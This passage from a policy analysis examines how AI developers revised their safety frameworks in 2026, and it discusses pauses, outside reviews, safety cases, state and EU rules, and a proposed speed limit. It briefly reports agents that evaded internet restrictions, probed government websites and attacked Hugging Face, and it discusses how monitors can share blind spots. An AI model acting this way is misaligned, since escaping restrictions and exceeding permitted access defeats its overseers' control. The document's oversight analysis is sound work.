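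OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. One of its criteria for the dangers it would track was that the harm had to be severe, which it defined as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Persuasion fits that definition less easily than a biological weapon does, so removing it follows from the criteria. But OpenAI wrote the criteria and removed the category in the same document. The replacement rules restrict what customers may do, while the old category would have stopped OpenAI from releasing a sufficiently persuasive model.

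### Telling a correction from a broken promise

The developer's distance from the threshold matters because a company that loosens a rule years ahead doesn't yet know whether it will benefit. The direction of the change also matters and is best judged by its effect, since extra detail can loosen a threshold by making it harder to reach.

A developer that changes a promise should have evidence it lacked when it made the promise, and that evidence should bear on the part that changed. RAND's finding that nobody can yet stop the most capable states is a good reason not to promise security against them, but it doesn't show that a company can safely build the model without that security.

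A developer that prominently states its right to revise a policy gives fairer warning than one that puts it in a footnote while employees describe the policy as binding. Whether people relied on the old rule affects what the developer owes them, but it doesn't show whether the new rule is better. An independent check helps most when outsiders can't see the evidence themselves.

The table applies these tests to four revisions. Earlier sections described two of them, the exclusion of sophisticated insiders from ASL-3 security and the longer interval between full assessments.

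| Test | Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | OpenAI drops persuasion, April 2025 | Anthropic 2.2 on insiders, May 2025 | Anthropic 2.0 on testing interval, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How near was the trigger? | Close for the lower AI research threshold, perhaps two years for the higher ones | One grade away | Eight days before the first ASL-3 release | Already missed once, by three days |
| Looser or tighter? | Looser on pausing, tighter on reporting | Looser | Looser | Looser |
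| What evidence supports it? | Two years' experience and RAND's report; little of it on the safety of going ahead | New criteria, but no published evidence that the danger had fallen | Little published at the time | About a year of use |
| Was the right to change plain? | In the text, but employees gave a different impression | Yes; OpenAI had labelled the first version a beta | In the text | In the text |
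| Who had relied on it? | Some recruits and supporters, by their own account | Unclear | Outsiders judging whether Anthropic met ASL-3 | Probably few people |
| Did anyone independent check? | No published review | No published review | No; an outside researcher objected afterwards | No published review |

The longer testing interval looks most like a correction, since Anthropic based it on experience and gained little commercially from it. The exclusion of insiders looks least like one, because Anthropic made it days before the rule would have applied and gave outsiders little evidence to examine.

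OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its tracked risk categories falls between a correction and a broken promise. The company had a coherent reason, but it was also close to a limit that would have blocked a release.

In Version 3.0, Anthropic corrected a mistake by dropping a security standard it couldn't meet, but it also broke a promise by dropping its commitment to hold back models that lacked adequate protection. It could have made the correction and still kept the promise, because a company that can't provide a safeguard can decline to build the model that needs it. Anthropic may have been right that declining would do no good, but people had understood that it was promising to make that sacrifice.

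### Did any company slow down?

Events in 2026 tested Karnofsky's prediction that no frontier company would slow down significantly because of a policy like this one. Within ten months, two companies had slowed down in some way, so whether the prediction held depends on how much they slowed and why.

#### OpenAI in August and September

OpenAI's August pause came closest to being caused by a written threshold. The company still had its largest planned training run on hold after it warned that Astra might have reached Critical, the level at which its framework called for a halt.

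But OpenAI resumed that run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*, and did not declare that Astra had reached Critical until 1 September, so the formal requirement to halt played no part in the August pause. The threshold probably still influenced the company, which cited the evidence about Astra as well as the attack on Hugging Face.

The September pause followed another incident, on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got round OpenAI's internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause other training, testing and use of tools by its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. In both accounts, OpenAI was reacting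 to agent behaviour for which its framework had no threshold.

#### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic was postponing its next frontier model for at least six weeks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

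Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" and pointed out that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If the gap is three months, six weeks is nearly half of it. But six weeks is short compared with the delay that Karnofsky thought the old policy might require. If security that could withstand state attackers took two years to build, six weeks would be about 6% of that time.

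Outsiders also have trouble checking the delay. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, notes that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date, and that the company alone decides when the work is good enough to resume. The post still accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic had disclosed one of more than a month in its share prospectus on 26 October, where a false statement would carry legal risk. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares jumped on the news. Tech Trenches puts the rise at about 7% but notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day anyway, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought the delay would cost.

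The same post says Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. If so, this delay was a bigger sacrifice than the six weeks. But for most of that time the company was working under version 3.0, which no longer promised to hold models back.

#### Whether a threshold required the delay

Anthropic's six-week delay can't have resulted from its AI research threshold. The company disclosed the delay on 26 October and didn't announce that it had met the threshold until 10 November. Even after the threshold was met, the policy required research projects and reporting but didn't require the company to stop. Amodei described the delay as a step towards a higher standard.

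The hold on releases is harder to classify. Tech Trenches says Anthropic is holding back some newer models until it improves the classifiers that block misuse. Anthropic still promises ASL-3 protections, which include such classifiers, so a written rule may have contributed to the hold, but none of these accounts links the two.

Karnofsky's prediction therefore still holds as worded, since no company is known to have slowed down significantly because of a written threshold. But the events of 2026 count against the wider belief that competition prevents a company from slowing down alone. Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a significant sacrifice. Six weeks is a weak example of such a pause, and four months without a general release of Mythos would be a better one.

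The old policy might have constrained Anthropic more, because it required ASL-4 security. If version 2.2 had still applied when Anthropic declared in November that it had met its AI research threshold, the company might have had to stop until it could protect its weights from states. It might also have delayed the declaration, or used its escape clause by pointing to a competitor. Nine months after Anthropic withdrew a similar rule for itself, Amodei used his November essay to ask for legislation that would bar every company from training or deploying models past set thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

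## Writing commitments that can be revised

A developer that writes commitments years ahead needs a way to correct them, but it could also use that process to escape them. The escape clauses in the previous section mostly address competitors with weaker safeguards. Developers and governments are also trying broader designs: public goals, published assessments, safety cases, legal duties and shared standards. These designs differ in what happens when the original judgement was wrong, and in what stops a developer from abusing its freedom to revise its commitments.

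### Goals that Anthropic publishes but doesn't promise to meet

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of safety projects with target dates. In the version current in November 2026, Anthropic (2026) warns that the goals may change, but says it will try not to lower one "because we simply can't execute". The old wording stays online in Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), so anyone can compare it with the outcome.

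| Goal set in February 2026 | Target date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Find jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders in the bug bounty programme | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October 2026 |
| Check that training and behaviour match Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October, partly unmet |
| Start ambitious security research projects | 1 April 2026 | Two started by 2 April; one follow-up deadline later moved from May to September |
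| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Internal report finished on 29 March; no further goal set |
| Publish policy proposals | 1 July 2026 | Declared met on 8 July |

Anthropic did well on the first goal, which was to build an internal method that could match the combined findings of hundreds of participants in a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders to report flaws. It built an automated system and compared it with the best human submission on eight questions, each put to three generations of classifier. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties ran for weeks or months.

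Anthropic assessed its own work here, and the comparison was narrower than the goal. The goal covered chemical and biological weapons, but Anthropic tested only biological classifiers. The comparison was also with the best human attack on each question, which is easier to beat than all the human attacks together. If ten people found ten different jailbreaks, a system that found one better jailbreak would win the comparison but miss the other ten.

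The company fell short of its plans involving Claude's Constitution, the document that describes how it wants its models to behave. It had planned to test its alignment arguments thoroughly, probably by building deliberately misaligned models and seeing whether its assessments caught them. It did some of this testing, but "not as extensively as we had intended". It also checked a sample of its training data against the Constitution, then stopped doing so routinely because the check found nothing that other reviews had missed.

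It is sensible to drop a check that finds nothing. Retiring the whole goal is harder to defend, because 22 days later Anthropic declared that it had met its AI research threshold. At that threshold, its policy calls for systematic assessments of its models' behaviour. That requirement remains in the policy, but the detailed account of how Anthropic would meet it is now in the archive.

Anthropic had already loosened this goal in July, and called the change a clarification. It first planned to publish changes to the Constitution within 90 days of "relevant internal updates". Under the new wording, the 90 days start when it deploys a model trained on the new text. If it rewrote the Constitution on 1 January and deployed the resulting model on 1 June, publication would be due by 1 April under the old wording and by 30 August under the new one.

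The security research shows why a company might want goals it can revise. One project was a study of how Anthropic's researchers could work under extreme security, including on isolated networks. In May, ten days before the first deadline, Anthropic postponed the study by four and a half months so that staff could work on more general improvements. It then doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. If it had written a fixed rule in May based on its doubts, it would have given up an approach it now expects to use.

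Anthropic loses little beyond some embarrassment if it misses a goal in its Roadmap. Its own staff may be the best check, since every full-time employee can read the unredacted version and many will know whether a project is really finished.

### Risk Reports and their reviewers

Anthropic can use a Risk Report to revise its assessment of a danger without rewriting a threshold. In the second report, published in August, it raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company also revised an earlier judgement about known chemical and biological weapons after discovering an eleven-month gap in its classifiers.

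Those classifiers are part of ASL-3, the firmest of Anthropic's remaining commitments, and nobody could have found the gap by reading the policy. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of the reports but changed his mind because Anthropic disclosed alarming facts it could have withheld. His praise assumes that the company didn't withhold the worst ones.

Outside reviewers can test that assumption. METR found that Anthropic had surveyed its staff about the model and counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR also thought the survey was too small and poorly framed to show much about the overall risk. It still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, based on evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests.

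METR published three more assessments in the autumn. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. Mowshowitz summarized METR's position as questioning the methodology while affirming that the risk was low.

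For the other two, METR had much more access, including internal data and interviews with staff. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI research by then, and Anthropic had denied in August that they had. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further. She said that the company seemed to have already crossed the threshold, based on her reading of her colleagues' findings and Anthropic's policy.

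METR published its review on 5 November, five days before Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. The review may have influenced the decision, though Anthropic had already warned investors that this could happen soon. METR's verdict came almost four months after the date it assessed, and METR had no power to hold anything back in the meantime.

#### What the public could check

The third assessment was the investigation described earlier into how much Anthropic's progress had sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The terms let METR disclose the redactions and explain whether its findings depended on them, so it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

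Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the redacted evidence was commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to speed up their own development. That is a good reason not to publish it, but readers who didn't trust Anthropic now have to rely on METR instead of checking the evidence themselves.

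METR has a fairly strong claim to that trust. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. A company could withdraw both from a reviewer it disliked. This is a weaker form of the problem in the earlier example, where a reviewer hoped the developer would hire it again.

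Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators in the next stage to have expertise, hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Six METR researchers have had access similar to an employee's since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture's independence is harder to establish because it also helps businesses adopt Claude.

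Anthropic could still choose the most lenient reviewers. According to its changelog, its Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power since April to approve the choice of reviewers and to request a review itself. This makes it harder for management to pick a lenient reviewer, though the Trust is part of Anthropic's own governance.

### Safety cases and who accepts them

A safety case breaks a main claim, such as "this training run is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe", into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. The misalignment chapter of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has this form. Its eight claims include that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment, which is a questionable choice because the assessment is about whether Claude models are misaligned.

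OpenAI's September proposal would require such arguments during training. A case required only before release would have come too late for the models that attacked Hugging Face in July.

A safety case is easy to correct because the developer can replace one piece of evidence, such as a biology test that no longer distinguishes between models, without changing the requirement to show low risk. Anthropic's first policy named its tests in advance, so the company was supposed to amend the policy before replacing one.

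The objection is that a developer that judges its own safety case still has discretion, now over the argument instead of the threshold. Mowshowitz criticized Anthropic's third policy for this, because the company promises a good argument and also decides what counts as one. Whether a developer meets its limit can depend on one small assumption. Suppose a dangerous action has to get past two monitors, and each misses 10% of such actions. If the monitors fail independently, 1% of the actions get through. If both run on the same model and have the same blind spots, the figure could be as high as 10%. A developer with a limit of 2% would pass under the first assumption and fail under the second, and it would probably have little direct evidence about which was right.

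Older industries have tried both arrangements. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required offshore operators to write safety cases and barred them from operating until a regulator had accepted the case. The manufacturer of the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft completed a safety case for them shortly before one caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that people had assumed an aircraft with some 30 years of service was safe anyway. An outside adviser also missed the problem.

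AI developers are now closer to the Nimrod arrangement. An outside examiner would need both the power and the willingness to reject a safety case and stop the run. Outsiders could most easily check the default in OpenAI's proposal, under which a developer that hasn't written the safety case has no permission to continue.

### Making a company follow its own framework

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework must explain how the company sets its thresholds for catastrophic risk, but the law doesn't specify where those thresholds should be.

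A company may change its framework at any time, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. So a developer can correct a mistake quickly, but it can also loosen a rule, release a model and explain the change afterwards. The law doesn't require the justification to be good. Kydland and Prescott suggested nearly the opposite for economic rules, which would take effect only after a two-year delay.

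A developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance or about how it manages catastrophic risk, though the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Even the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company that the main duties cover. Such a fine wouldn't outweigh the profit from a major launch, so the bad publicity and the risk of further lawsuits probably matter more.

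The first prominent allegation came within weeks, in February 2026, when a watchdog group called The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity, and the group argued that it hadn't applied the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required for such models. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It said it was confident it had complied. No regulator or court appears to have ruled on the complaint.

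California's November lawsuit over OpenAI's loss-of-control incidents could raise similar questions. If the court considers OpenAI's framework, it may have to decide whether a capability test counts as "large-scale internal use".

#### A reason to write less

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own published commitments gives them a reason to write vaguer ones. Suppose two developers each export model weights 2,000 times a year. The first has published a rule that two people must approve every export, and its staff forget twice, so it could face fines of up to $2 million. The second has promised only "appropriate controls" and lets one person approve everything. The first developer protects its weights better, but it is the only one a prosecutor can easily fine.

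A developer can also keep its more ambitious promises out of the document the law covers. Anthropic publishes a separate "frontier compliance framework" to satisfy SB 53 and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, calls the compliance document a weaker alternative with no binding provisions on the internal use of models. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the arrangement as necessary for flexibility.

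If Anthropic could be fined for breaking any sentence of its voluntary policy, it would probably have deleted some of the more demanding ones. But people may assume that this well-known policy is the one the state enforces. The ban on misleading statements gives them some protection, because it covers what a company says in any document about managing catastrophic risk.

#### What a legal minimum changes

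If the law required two people to approve every export, the second developer in the example would gain nothing by writing a vaguer framework. A legal minimum removes the reward for vagueness on every subject it covers. But legislators must then predict which rules will be needed, and they usually take longer than a company to correct a mistake.

The EU's Code of Practice avoids part of this problem by having each developer choose its own measurable risk tiers. For each risk, at least one tier must be a level the model hasn't yet reached, so a developer whose model passes its highest tier has to define another. The developer must also leave a safety margin and explain how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer has to take further measures, which may mean withholding or withdrawing the model. A developer can revise its framework but has to log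 how and why.

A developer that sets an unmeasurable threshold is failing to follow the Code. A developer could still choose a measurable tier that is far too high, and outsiders may not notice, because companies send the full framework to the European Commission's AI Office and may publish only a summary. The AI Office can question the choice. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that refuse still have to show that they comply with the AI Act. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide revenue. It doesn't appear to have fined any developer over a framework yet.

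### A speed limit for every developer

A company that makes binding commitments still has to worry about rivals that don't. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and pacing the frontier. Amodei called the proposal an "early outline".

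Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes principles under which companies would have to assess risks before training or internally using an advanced model. Independent testers would examine the model, and the government could block it if it was unsafe. A legislature or agency would still have to write the safety thresholds for blocking a model, and would face the difficulties described so far. OpenAI's perplexity proposal also lacks a threshold, since it names a measure but no limit.

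The most concrete part is the speed limit. According to Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*, a new model with significantly higher capabilities could not help improve future frontier models for perhaps the first 60 to 90 days, and an authorised agency could extend the wait. In an essay quoted in Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026), Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself.

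The comparison fits because a fixed wait slows fast research much more than slow research. Suppose a developer needs 180 days to build its next model with the AI it already uses. Its newest model would make the work two or ten times as fast, but the developer can't use it until the wait is over. The table shows how many days the work would then take.

| Effect of the new model | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
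|---|---|---|---|
| Work goes twice as fast | 90 | 97 | 135 |
| Work goes ten times as fast | 18 | 31 | 99 |

If AI doubles the speed of the work, Anthropic's 14-day trial delays the developer by only a week. If AI speeds it up tenfold, a 90-day wait makes the work take more than five times as long as it would with no wait. If AI could do the work almost instantly, a 14-day wait would still allow about 26 generations of models a year, and a 90-day wait would allow about four.

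Andrew Yoon, head of research at the nonprofit CivAI, told TechCrunch that even Amodei's longer periods were "too fast", and that nothing in the proposals would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. The example partly supports him, because progress could double without breaking the rule, and four generations a year might still be too many if each brought new dangers. But the wait, which the agency could lengthen, would prevent the most extreme form of the feedback loop.

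The number of days is easy to check, but it is much harder to judge when training ended and whether the new model is "significantly" more capable. A developer could release a series of small improvements, none of which counted as significant, even though ten improvements of 5% each would compound to a gain of 63%. Anthropic's exemption for safety research adds to the difficulty, because methods that make a model easier to supervise can also make it more useful for other research.

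The wait would be easier to lengthen than to shorten. Amodei describes a power to extend it, so an agency could act quickly if 90 days proved too short, but a wait that proved too long might stay in force until Congress changed the law. This bias is reasonable if the harm from moving too fast is much harder to reverse than the harm from waiting too long. Anthropic can change the 14 days or the exemptions in its own trial by itself, although its embedded evaluators might notice.

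#### Doubts about the regulator and the proposer

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, of the AI Futures Project, think judging models one at a time is bound to fail because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become. They warn that companies could continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval", according to Common Dreams. This is a serious objection to the testing requirements, but it applies less to the waiting period, which covers a new model regardless of its test results.

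Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of an AI video start-up, argues that the plan depends on a regulator nobody checks, and that expensive rules would protect the companies that helped write them. An agency would be easier to hold to account if it had to publish its reasons for extending a wait, though some of its evidence would be as sensitive as the evidence Anthropic redacted.

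Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the think tank LawAI, agrees with much of the essay but doubts that Anthropic will support it in practice. He says the company has backed just one federal bill, a draft from October that, according to Common Dreams, would have overridden some state AI laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models. Amodei has now promised to make laws based on his principles one of his top priorities. Bullock suggests writing a strong bill based on those principles and asking Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports the bill.

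### How the designs compare

The last two rows separate Amodei's proposed law from the rule that Anthropic is already trying, because a different party would revise each one.

| Design | Can outsiders check it? | Who corrects a mistake, and how easily? | What limits abuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Safety Roadmap | Partly; Anthropic grades itself and redacts some goals | Anthropic, at any time, with a dated explanation | Publicity, and staff who can read the full text |
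| Risk Reports with outside review | Mostly through reviewers, who see more than the public | Anthropic, in the next report | Reviewers can disagree in public but can't stop a model |
| Safety cases during training | Easy to see whether one exists if the developer publishes it; hard to judge | The developer, by changing the evidence or argument | Little, unless an outsider can reject the case |
| SB 53 | Yes for the text and reasons; no for vague promises | The developer, with up to 30 days to explain | Fines of up to $1 million and a ban on misleading statements |
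| EU Code of Practice | The AI Office can; the public may see only a summary | The developer, with a logged reason | Measurable tiers are compulsory for signatories, and the Commission can fine |
| Proposed 60- to 90-day wait | Yes for the dates; less so for which models and work it covers | An agency can lengthen it; shortening it may need a new law | It would bind rivals too, but depends on the regulator |
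| Anthropic's 14-day trial | Only with access to internal records | Anthropic, at any time | Reputation and embedded evaluators |
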